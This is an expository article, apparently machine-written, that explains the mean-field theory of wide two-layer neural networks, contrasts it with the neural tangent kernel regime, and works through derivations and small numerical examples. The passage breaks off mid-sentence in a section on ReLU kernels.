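# Mean-field theory of two-layer neural networks and how it differs from the neural tangent kernel regime

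## Two-layer networks, kernels and the two infinite-width limits

Mean-field theory describes how a very wide neural network with one hidden layer changes during training by gradient descent. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the function it computes fits a set of examples. That function depends only on how the parameters are distributed across the hidden units, so when there are thousands of units, the theory tracks this distribution instead of each unit.

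The neural tangent kernel theory also describes very wide networks, but it predicts that each unit barely moves during training and that the whole network behaves like kernel regression, an older and simpler method. The two theories are compatible because they divide the sum over the hidden units by different factors.

### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a single number:

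$$f(x) = s_N \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i).$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The parameters of neuron $i$ are its $d$ input weights $w_i$, its bias $b_i$ and its output weight $a_i$. All neurons share the same fixed activation function $\sigma$. $N$ is the width, and $s_N$ is a factor that depends only on $N$. Some authors count layers differently and call the same object a one-layer network or a network with a single hidden layer.

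The two activations that matter most here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, and the step function, which equals 1 for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) treats both as powers of the positive part of $z$, with exponent 1 for the ReLU and 0 for the step. With either activation, a neuron divides the input space along the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=0$ and outputs zero on one side. For example, a ReLU neuron with $w=(1,-1)$, $b=0.5$ and $a=2$ adds 2 to the sum at $x=(1,0.5)$, where the activation receives 1, and adds nothing at $x=(0,1)$, where it receives $-0.5$.

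Training uses $n$ examples, each an input $x_j$ with a target $y_j$. The squared loss measures the misfit:

$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_j)^2, \qquad r(x_j) = y_j - f(x_j).$$

The residual $r$ is the target minus the current output. Some papers drop the one half or sum over the examples instead of averaging, which changes only the speed of training. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters, written together as $\theta$, follow a smooth curve satisfying $d\theta/dt=-\nabla_\theta L$. Stochastic gradient descent, the version commonly used in practice, computes each step from one or a few examples.

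### The tangent kernel

How does training on one example change the output at another input? The chain rule, applied first to the loss and then to the output, settles it in three lines:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac1n\sum_{j} r(x_j)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = \frac1n\sum_{j} K(x,x_j)\,r(x_j), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

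The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It is large when the same parameter changes raise the output at both $x$ and $x'$, and zero when the outputs respond to unrelated changes. The derivation does not depend on the network's width or number of layers, so every model whose output is differentiable in its parameters has a tangent kernel.

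Along gradient flow the loss changes at the rate $-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} r(x_i)K(x_i,x_j)r(x_j)$. The $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values is a matrix of inner products, so this rate is never positive and the loss never rises. To guarantee that the loss reaches zero, the matrix must also stay invertible, with its smallest eigenvalue bounded away from zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the matrix is invertible for their infinite-width kernel, provided the inputs lie on the unit sphere and $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

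The equation for $f$ looks linear, but in general it is not, because $K$ depends on the parameters and the parameters move. In one case $K$ stays exactly fixed. If the input weights and biases keep their random initial values and training changes only the output weights, then $f$ is linear in everything that moves, and

$$K(x,x') = s_N^2\sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x'+b_i).$$

This is the random feature method, which Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) use in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* as the starting point for both theories of wide networks. If the input weights and biases are also trained, the kernel gains a second term that contains the output weights and the derivative of $\sigma$, and both terms change during training.

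### Kernel regression

Suppose, though, that $K$ does stay fixed. Every change in $f(x)$ is then a weighted sum of the values $K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_n)$, so the trained function must have the form $f_0(x)+\sum_j c_j K(x,x_j)$, where $f_0$ is the output before training. The requirement that the function fit all the examples determines the coefficients. Write $\mathbf{K}$ for the table of kernel values between training inputs and $k(x)$ for the list of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The result is

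$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\,(y - f_0(X)),$$

where $y$ collects the targets and $f_0(X)$ the initial outputs at the training inputs. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give this formula along with its value at every earlier time. If the network starts at zero output, only $k(x)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}y$ remains, and that is the prediction of kernel regression.

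Two training points are enough to see it work. Take the kernel $K(x,x')=1+x\cdot x'$, the inputs $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, the targets $y_1=3$ and $y_2=0$, and zero initial output. Then

$$\mathbf{K}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{K}^{-1}y=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad f_\infty(x)=2K(x,x_1)-K(x,x_2).$$

At $x_1$ this gives $4-1=3$ and at $x_2$ it gives $2-2=0$, as required. At a new input halfway between them on the unit circle, both kernel values are about 1.71, and so is the prediction. At $(-1,0)$ the kernel values are 0 and 1, and the prediction is $-1$.

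At the start of training, the residuals are 3 and 0, so the output at $x_1$ rises at rate $\frac12\cdot2\cdot3=3$. Because the two points are coupled, the output at $x_2$ also rises, at rate $\frac12\cdot1\cdot3=1.5$, although it was already correct. Training has to undo the resulting error later.

Many functions fit the two points, and kernel regression returns the one with the smallest reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, a measure of a function's size that is determined by the kernel. For this kernel, the functions have the form $u\cdot x+c$, and the squared norm is $|u|^2+c^2$. The solution above is $2x^{(1)}-x^{(2)}+1$, where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th coordinate of $x$, and its squared norm is 6. The function $3x^{(1)}$ also fits the two points, but its squared norm is 9.

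Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, point out that some authors use "kernel regression" for a method that averages the labels of nearby points, and "kernel ridge regression" for the global fit. The formula here is the global fit without the ridge penalty on large coefficients.

### Two ways to let the width grow

The factor $s_N$ has two standard choices:

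$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Mean-field scaling divides the sum over the $N$ neurons by $N$. With suitable learning rates, each neuron then moves a distance of order one during training. As $N$ grows, the network's function comes to depend only on the distribution of the neurons' parameters, and training changes both this distribution and the kernel. NTK scaling divides the sum by $\sqrt N$, and each neuron moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$. As $N$ grows, the kernel stays fixed at its initial value, so training becomes kernel regression.

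Because the mean-field network has a factor $1/N$ in front, the gradient for each neuron is also of order $1/N$, and an ordinary step would hardly move the neuron. To compensate, some papers multiply the step size by $N$ and others take $N$ times as many steps, and both give the same limit. Under NTK scaling with ten thousand neurons, each neuron stays within roughly a hundredth of a unit of where it started.

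The two scalings also give different outputs before training. Independent random neurons with mean zero largely cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt N$. Under NTK scaling, the untrained network is therefore a random function of order one that tends to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Under mean-field scaling, the untrained output shrinks to zero.

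The factor $1/\sqrt N$ is one of many that lead to lazy training, in which the loss falls a long way while the model stays close to its linear approximation at initialization. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), who named this behavior in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, write the factor as a general function of the width. They show that, for smooth neurons drawn independently with mean zero, any factor shrinking more slowly than $1/N$ leads to lazy training. Only $1/N$, their critical case, leads to the mean-field limit. In the notation $f=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, an output scale $\alpha$ of order one gives the mean-field regime and a growing $\alpha$ gives the lazy one, with $\alpha=\sqrt N$ as the NTK case.

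### Where the two limits came from

The idea of replacing a network by a distribution of neurons is older than either theory. It was attractive because it can make training a convex problem, which has no bad local minima, whereas the loss of a finite network generally does have them as a function of its input weights. *Convex Neural Networks*, by Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, considers a network that contains every possible hidden unit, so that only the output weights remain to be learned. The output is linear in those weights, which makes the squared loss convex. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values keeps the number of active units finite, and the paper proves that, for one common classification loss, $n+1$ units suffice for $n$ training examples. However, adding a unit requires finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard when the input dimension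 can grow.

Bach extended the same construction, showing that penalising the absolute values of the output weights gives the variation norm, while penalising their squares gives an RKHS norm. Both norms measure the size of a function, but a single neuron has a small variation norm and in general no finite RKHS norm. His bounds on the amount of data required were good when the target depends on only a few directions of the input, but he found no algorithm that provably achieves them in polynomial time.

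Four papers from April and May 2018 addressed what plain gradient descent does to a wide network, which none of this work had covered. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, follows an equation for the neuron distribution when the network is wide and the steps are small. They also explained why convexity alone does not guarantee success. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously, like particles of a gas, and cannot make them vanish in one place and reappear in another. In one test they trained 800 neurons on 40-dimensional data to separate two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and different spreads, and histograms of the weights' lengths matched the numerical solution of the equation.

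Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, also started from the particle picture. They found that a finite network deviates from its limit by order $1/\sqrt N$, and that under certain conditions this deviation shrinks to order $1/N$ late in training. Their arguments are formal asymptotics rather than full proofs. They also described how the network's output evolves using a time-dependent kernel, which gives the mean-field form of the tangent kernel equation.

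Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if the distribution of neurons converges under the flow, it converges to a global minimum, provided that the initial neurons are spread widely enough and the output scales in a regular way with the parameters, as it does for ReLU networks. The theorem gives no convergence rate and no width sufficient for the result to hold.

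Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved a law of large numbers for the parameters and showed that any fixed number of neurons become independent as the width $N$ grows, which is known as propagation of chaos. They trained networks with 1,000 to 250,000 neurons on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. The histograms of the trained output weights were nearly identical for networks with 10,000 or more neurons. Their theorem requires a bounded activation with two continuous derivatives, which rules out the ReLU and the step function.

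Jacot and colleagues followed in June 2018 with a paper on networks of any depth under NTK scaling. In its two main theorems, they proved that in the limit of infinite width the random kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic function, and that it then stays constant throughout training. The second theorem again assumes a smooth activation, though they doubted that this was strictly necessary.

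For some months, the two lines of work seemed to be competing accounts of the same networks. The lazy-training paper of December 2018 traced the difference to scale, and in February 2019 Mei and colleagues derived kernel behaviour from the mean-field equation by raising $\alpha$. They argued that, with a suitable initial scale, a single network shows kernel behaviour early in training and mean-field behaviour later.

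Researchers also disagreed about which limit better describes the networks people use. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation closely tracked the training of wide networks, including some practical architectures. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for images lost accuracy when pushed into the lazy regime. These findings can both hold because Lee and colleagues compared wide networks with their own linear approximations, while Chizat and colleagues compared lazy networks with ordinary ones.

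### Two other theories named "mean-field"

The term "mean-field" comes from statistical physics, where it means replacing a particle's interactions with all the others by their average effect. Deep learning researchers also use it for at least two theories on other subjects, which a search for "mean-field neural networks" will turn up.

One kind of mean-field theory describes how signals pass through untrained deep networks. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) studies layers with independent Gaussian weights. In a wide layer, each neuron's input is a sum of many uncorrelated terms, so it is nearly Gaussian, and a few variances and correlations describe how a signal changes from layer to layer. Depending on the variance of the weights and biases, the network is either ordered, meaning that different inputs become more alike as they pass through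 the layers, or chaotic, meaning that similar inputs become less alike. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) uses the theory to predict how deep a network can be and still train. The theory covers the distribution of neurons at random initialization, but not how that distribution changes during training.

The other concerns Bayesian networks, which condition a prior distribution over parameters on the data instead of training by gradient descent. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the data reweight the prior distribution of a single neuron by a factor $e^{-g}$, where $g$ itself depends on the reweighted distribution. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on the passage from Gaussian processes to feature learning survey several ways to derive such self-consistent equations. This theory is easy to confuse with the gradient-flow one because both have a neuron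 distribution and propagation of chaos. Unlike gradient flow, however, reweighting cannot put neurons where the prior had none. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) draws a parallel between the lazy regime and the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes under the simplest limit.

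## Writing the network as a distribution of neurons

The mean-field network's output is an average over its neurons, so it depends only on which parameter values occur and in what proportions. Here $\theta=(a,w,b)$ denotes the parameters of a single neuron, and $h(x;\theta)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ is its contribution at input $x$. The expectation $\mathbb E$ is over the training set if training reuses examples, or over the whole data distribution if each example is used only once.

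### From a sum to an integral

Put a mass of $1/N$ at each of the $N$ points $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ and call the resulting probability distribution $\rho$. Then

$$f(x;\rho)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x;\theta_i)=\int h(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

Everything so far is exact. The integral also makes sense when $\rho$ is a smooth density, and then it describes an infinitely wide network. All $N!$ orderings of the same neurons give the same $\rho$.

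In 2018 Mei and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the best loss of an $N$-neuron network exceeds the best loss over all distributions $\rho$ by at most a constant divided by $N$. The bound comes from drawing $N$ neurons independently from the best distribution. The output at each input is then an average of $N$ independent terms, so its variance is of order $1/N$, and the squared loss rises by about that much on average.

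As Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden point out, the output depends on $\rho$ only through the average output weight at each $(w,b)$, so replacing a neuron with $a=1$ by two half-mass neurons at the same $(w,b)$ with $a=3$ and $a=-1$ doesn't change the function. The two networks train differently, however, because the speed of a neuron's input weights depends on its own $a$. The equations of motion therefore depend on the full distribution.

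### The loss is convex in the distribution

The output is linear in $\rho$. If a fraction $s$ of the neurons comes from $\rho_1$ and the rest from $\rho_0$, the output is $s f(x;\rho_1)+(1-s)f(x;\rho_0)$. The squared loss is convex in the output, so

$$L(\rho)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x;\rho))^2\big]$$

is convex in $\rho$: the loss of a mixture never exceeds the same mixture of the two losses.

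The loss is not convex in the parameters themselves, even for two ReLU neurons without biases. Let the target be $|x|$ in one dimension. The neurons $(a,w)=(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ fit it exactly, and so do the same neurons in swapped order. Halfway between these two parameter settings, both neurons have $w=0$ and the network outputs zero everywhere. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at the two minima, which is impossible for a convex function. Both settings give the same distribution of neurons, so any mixture of the two distributions still fits.

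Expanding the square separates the loss into a part for single neurons and a part for pairs:

$$L(\rho)=\tfrac12\mathbb E[y^2]+\int V(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)+\tfrac12\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta)\rho(d\theta'),$$

$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[\,y\,h(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\,h(x;\theta)\,h(x;\theta')].$$

The potential $V$ measures how well a neuron matches the target, and is negative when the two are positively correlated. $U$ measures how much two neurons overlap, and is large when they produce similar outputs. A low loss therefore requires neurons that match the target without all duplicating one another. Papers that define the loss without the factor of one half have $2V$ and $U$ in place of $V$ and $\frac12U$.

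Adding a little mass at $\theta$ changes the loss at the rate

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')=-\mathbb E[\,r(x)\,h(x;\theta)],$$

where $r=y-f$ is the residual. The second form follows by combining the two averages. The other neurons thus affect $\Psi$ only through the residual.

### The velocity of one neuron

Differentiating the finite-network loss with respect to $\theta_i$ gives $\frac1N\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\rho)$. The mean-field learning rate cancels the factor $1/N$, so the velocity is

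$$v(\theta)=-\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)=\mathbb E[\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta)],$$

or, for each parameter separately,

$$\dot a=\mathbb E[r\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)],\qquad \dot w=a\,\mathbb E[r\,\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)\,x],\qquad \dot b=a\,\mathbb E[r\,\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)].$$

The output weight grows when the neuron's activation correlates with the remaining error. The input weights and the bias move at a speed proportional to $|a|$, so if a neuron starts with $a=0$, only its output weight changes at first.

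The two layers can have different learning rates. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) let the output weights move faster by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ and keep every $w_i$ on the unit sphere. Each learning rate multiplies the corresponding components of $v$, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

### The continuity equation

If every neuron at $\theta$ moves with velocity $v(\theta)$, how does $\rho$ change? Take any smooth function $\chi(\theta)$ that vanishes far away and follow its average over the neurons. The chain rule gives

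$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\chi\,d\rho_t=\int\nabla\chi(\theta)\cdot v(\theta)\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

Integration by parts moves the gradient from $\chi$ to $\rho_t v$. Since $\chi$ is arbitrary,

$$\partial_t\rho_t=-\nabla\cdot(\rho_t v)=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

This is the continuity equation, which also describes conservation of mass in a fluid. The mass in a region changes only by flow across the region's boundary. The equation is nonlinear because $\Psi$ depends on $\rho_t$.

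Under gradient flow, even a network of four neurons exactly satisfies this equation in the averaged form with $\chi$. The width enters only through the initial condition, which is a set of $N$ random points for a finite network and a fixed distribution $\rho_0$ in the infinite-width limit. Training with finite steps and randomly chosen examples adds further errors, which shrink with the step size.

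Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of variables in the equation. In Mei and colleagues' test with two Gaussian clouds, rotating the input leaves the problem unchanged, so a rotationally symmetric $\rho_0$ stays symmetric, and the equation for 40-dimensional weights reduces to one for $|w|$ alone. No finite set of neurons has this symmetry. When the clouds differ only within a subspace and the ReLU neurons have trainable $a$ and $b$, the equation needs only four variables: $a$, $b$, and the lengths of the components of $w$ inside and orthogonal to the subspace.

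### Gradient flow in Wasserstein space

The continuity equation is a form of steepest descent on $L(\rho)$ if we measure distance between distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W_2(\rho_0,\rho_1)$, the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn $\rho_0$ into $\rho_1$. For two networks of equal width, $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance between paired neurons, using the pairing that makes this distance smallest. Wasserstein space is the set of distributions with this distance.

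Ordinary gradient flow moves, over a short time $\tau$, approximately to the point that minimises $L(\theta)+|\theta-\theta_t|^2/2\tau$. Its Wasserstein counterpart replaces the points by distributions:

$$\rho_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\rho\Big\{L(\rho)+\frac1{2\tau}W_2(\rho,\rho_t)^2\Big\}.$$

If a neuron at $\theta$ shifts by a small $\delta$, the quantity in braces changes by $\nabla\Psi\cdot\delta+|\delta|^2/2\tau$ per unit of mass. This is smallest at $\delta=-\tau\nabla\Psi$, and dividing by $\tau$ gives the velocity already derived. If instead a small fraction $s$ of the neurons jumps a fixed distance $\ell$ to a much better place, the loss falls by roughly $sG$ for some fixed $G$, while the distance term rises by $s\ell^2/2\tau$. For small enough $\tau$, the rise exceeds the fall, however good the destination, so the jump increases the quantity in braces.

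### Why convexity is not enough

The convex loss falls along the straight path from a bad distribution to a good one, but that path requires neurons to jump. Wasserstein gradient flow can therefore stop where the convex problem has no minimum. Along the flow,

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\int|\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)|^2\,\rho_t(d\theta),$$

which says that the loss falls at the mean squared speed of the neurons. The flow stops once $\nabla\Psi=0$ at every neuron. A global minimum requires more: every neuron must sit where $\Psi$ takes its lowest value over all possible parameters.

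Mei and colleagues built an example in which the difference matters. They trained 800 neurons on the two-cloud problem in 320 dimensions, with no trainable output weights and an activation that dips before it rises. They started from weights of typical length 0.1 or 0.4, and stochastic gradient descent settled at a low loss in one case and a high loss in the other. The reduced equation for $|w|$ reproduced both runs.

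Trainable output weights remove some of these traps. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden note that $\Psi$ is then $a$ times a function $\psi(w,b)=-\mathbb E[r\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)]$, and that the velocity of $a$ is $-\psi$. At rest, $\psi$ must vanish at every $(w,b)$ present in the network, so the residual is uncorrelated with every feature the network has. If those features are rich enough, the residual must be zero. The flow can still get stuck if a feature is missing, so convergence theorems assume a widely spread $\rho_0$. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), for instance, assumes full support and also that the flow converges.

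High-dimensional inputs make missing features common. Chen and Ge (2024), in *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input*, consider standard Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on a few directions, such as $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$, where the $z_i$ are coordinates of the input. If the initial weights have variance $1/d$ per coordinate, neurons start with almost no weight on $z_2$ and $z_3$. A neuron with zero weight on both has exactly zero velocity in those directions, because for fixed $z_1$ the target is uncorrelated with $z_2$ and with $z_3$. With zero initial output, the loss starts at 1. By their theorem, which assumes a smooth bounded activation, it cannot fall below $\frac12-C/\sqrt d$ within any fixed training time, where $C$ depends on that time but not on $d$. Training for a time that grows with $d$ may reach a lower loss.

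### Noise adds diffusion

One remedy is to add random noise to each gradient step. With step size $\eta$, noise level $1/\beta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the update becomes

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\big(v(\theta_i)-\lambda\theta_i\big)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_i,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. Noise of size $\sqrt\eta$ has a lasting effect because variances add: over $1/\eta$ steps the total variance is $2/\beta$ per coordinate, whatever the step size. To find the effect on $\rho$, expand $\chi(\theta)$ to second order over one step. The noise contributes $\frac{\eta}{\beta}\Delta\chi$ on average, where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, and two integrations by parts turn this into a diffusion term:

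$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t\nabla\big[\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)+\tfrac\lambda2|\theta|^2\big]\Big)+\frac1\beta\Delta\rho_t.$$

Since $\Delta\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\log\rho)$, diffusion has the same effect as adding $\frac1\beta\log\rho$ to the potential, which pushes neurons away from crowded regions. The equation is therefore still a Wasserstein gradient flow, now for

$$F(\rho)=L(\rho)+\frac\lambda2\int|\theta|^2d\rho+\frac1\beta\int\rho\log\rho\,d\theta.$$

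The last term is minus the entropy, divided by $\beta$. Diffusion spreads $\rho$ over the whole parameter space, so the only stationary distribution is the minimizer of $F$, whose density is proportional to $\exp\{-\beta[\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)+\frac\lambda2|\theta|^2]\}$. This formula defines $\rho_*$ only implicitly, because $\rho_*$ appears on both sides. Mei and colleagues proved convergence to $\rho_*$ for smooth, bounded activations. Without weight decay, the neurons could diffuse away to infinity. Because of the noise, the loss at the minimum of $F$ can exceed the lowest possible loss by a constant times $(d+2)/\beta$, where $d+2$ is the number of parameters per neuron.

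Recent papers call the process mean-field Langevin dynamics. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) writes the penalty as a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of neurons departs from a reference distribution. With a Gaussian reference, the penalty equals the sum of the entropy and weight-decay terms, up to a constant.

This injected noise differs from the noise of choosing examples at random. Random examples perturb each step by an amount of order $\eta$, so the variance accumulated over $1/\eta$ steps is only of order $\eta$ and vanishes with the step size. One example also moves all neurons at once, whereas the $\xi_i$ are independent across neurons. To isolate the injected noise, *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) computes each gradient from the whole training set.

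### The residual equation and the kernel

The noiseless flow also determines how the error shrinks. Differentiate $f(x;\rho_t)=\int h\,d\rho_t$, using the rule for the average of a function over moving neurons:

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=\int\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta)\cdot v(\theta)\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

Now insert $v(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x'}[r(x')\nabla_\theta h(x';\theta)]$ and exchange the two averages. The target does not change, so $dr/dt=-df/dt$ and

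$$\frac{d r(x)}{dt}=-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H_{\rho_t}(x,x')\,r(x')\big],$$

$$H_\rho(x,x')=\int\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x';\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

$H_\rho$ is the mean-field NTK. With $z=w\cdot x+b$ and $\tilde z=w\cdot x'+b$, it reads

$$H_\rho(x,x')=\int\Big[\sigma(z)\sigma(\tilde z)+a^2\,\sigma'(z)\sigma'(\tilde z)\,(x\cdot x'+1)\Big]\rho(da,dw,db).$$

The first term comes from training the output weights. In the second term, $x\cdot x'$ comes from the input weights and the 1 from the bias. If the layers have separate learning rates, each layer's rate multiplies its term.

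For a finite network, the tangent kernel under mean-field scaling is $H_\rho/N$, and multiplying the gradient by $N$ gives $H_\rho$. Under NTK scaling, the tangent kernel of the same neurons is $H_\rho$ without this rescaling. The two regimes therefore start from the same kernel but differ in how far the neurons move during training.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden show that, for any function $r$, the average $\mathbb E_{x,x'}[r(x)H_\rho(x,x')r(x')]$ equals $\int|\mathbb E[r\nabla_\theta h]|^2d\rho$. When $r$ is the residual, this average is the mean squared speed of the neurons.

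### The coupled pair

Together, the two equations are

$$\partial_t\rho_t=-\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\mathbb E[r_t\nabla_\theta h]\big),\qquad \frac{d r_t(x)}{dt}=-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H_{\rho_t}(x,x')\,r_t(x')\big].$$

The neuron distribution sets the kernel, the kernel determines how fast the residual shrinks, and the residual moves the neurons. The equation for $\rho_t$ is sufficient alone, since $\rho_t$ determines $r_t$, but the residual equation also needs the current kernel. Using both equations is helpful because it separates the speed of the neurons from the speed of the error. In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues described these dynamics as kernel boosting, the repeated fitting of the remaining error with a kernel, except that the kernel changes over time. A large output scale $\alpha$ slows the neurons relative to the error.

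The kernel has a rate of change of its own, from the same rule for averages:

$$\frac{d}{dt}H_{\rho_t}(x,x')=\int\nabla_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x';\theta)\big]\cdot v(\theta)\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

Since $v$ is proportional to the residual, the kernel stops moving once the network fits the data.

### Four neurons and two data points

Take ReLU neurons with one-dimensional input, and the data $x_1=1$, $y_1=2.5$ and $x_2=-1$, $y_2=0.5$. The distribution $\rho$ puts mass $\frac14$ on each of four neurons:

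| Neuron | Start $(a,w,b)$ | $wx_1+b$ | $wx_2+b$ | Velocity | After a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 0.1, 1.1) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 1, 0) |

At $x_1$, neurons 1 and 3 contribute 1 each and the others contribute 0, so the output is $\frac14(1+1)=0.5$. At $x_2$, neurons 2 and 3 also produce an output of 0.5. The residuals are therefore 2 and 0, and the loss is $\frac14(2^2+0^2)=1$.

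For neuron 1, the match with the target is $V=-\frac12(2.5\cdot1)=-1.25$ and the average overlap with the network is $\frac12(1\cdot0.5)=0.25$, so the potential is $\Psi=-1.25+0.25=-1$. For neuron 2, the match is $-0.25$ and the overlap is $0.25$, so $\Psi=0$.

The second residual is zero, so the velocity of each neuron is $\frac12\cdot2\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x_1;\theta)$. This equals $(w+b,\,a,\,a)$ for a neuron active at $x_1=1$ and zero for an inactive one. Neuron 4 has $a=0$, so only its output weight changes.

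In the kernel, a neuron active at $x_1$ adds $(w+b)^2+2a^2$ to $H_\rho(x_1,x_1)$, which gives $\frac14(3+0+3+1)=1.75$. Only neuron 3 is active at both points, and there $x_1x_2+1=0$, so $H_\rho(x_1,x_2)=\frac14$. The full table of kernel values before and after the step is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.75&0.25\\0.25&1.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2.185&0.30\\0.30&1.605\end{pmatrix}.$$

The initial kernel predicts that the output at $x_1$ rises at the rate $\frac12\cdot1.75\cdot2=1.75$, reaching 0.675 after the step. The true value is $\frac14(1.32+1.32+0.1)=0.685$. The output at $x_2$ was already correct, but it rises from 0.5 to 0.525 because neuron 3 contributes to the output at both points. The loss falls from 1 to about 0.824. It initially falls at the rate 1.75, which equals the mean squared speed of the neurons, $\frac14(3+0+3+1)$.

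The residuals are now 1.815 and $-0.025$. With the new kernel, the error at $x_1$ shrinks at a rate of 1.98, compared with the 1.59 that the initial kernel would give. The kernel grew because neurons 1 and 3 already pushed the output in the right direction, and the step increased both their output weights and their activations.

With 10,000 neurons split equally among the same four positions, NTK scaling, and targets chosen to give the same residuals, each neuron would move a hundredth as far in the same step. $H_\rho(x_1,x_1)$ would rise by about 0.2 percent instead of 25 percent.

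## Computing the kernel for ReLU networks

With ReLU neurons, the mean-field NTK is simple enough to compute by hand. The derivative $\sigma'(z)$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise, so only neurons active on both inputs contribute to the average that defines $H_\rho$.

If the directions of the neurons' weights are uniformly distributed, this average has a closed form that depends on the lengths of the inputs, the angle $\varphi$ between them, and two averages over the neurons. For other distributions, one can average over the neurons numerically.

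### The bias as an extra coordinate

Appending a constant 1 to every input removes the need to treat the bias separately. With $\bar x=(x,1)$ and $\bar w=(w,b)$, the activation's argument and the kernel's factor $x\cdot x'+1$ become plain inner products:

$$w\cdot x+b=\bar w\cdot\bar x,\qquad x\cdot x'+1=\bar x\cdot\bar x'.$$

*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) and many other papers use this device. From here on, $x$ and $w$ include the extra coordinate whenever the network has trainable biases, so they have $D = d+1$ coordinates with biases and $D = d$ without. With biases, $|w|^2$ includes $b^2$, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the extended inputs.

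### The output-weight part and the input-weight part

The kernel is a sum $H_\rho=H_{\text{out}}+H_{\text{in}}$, with

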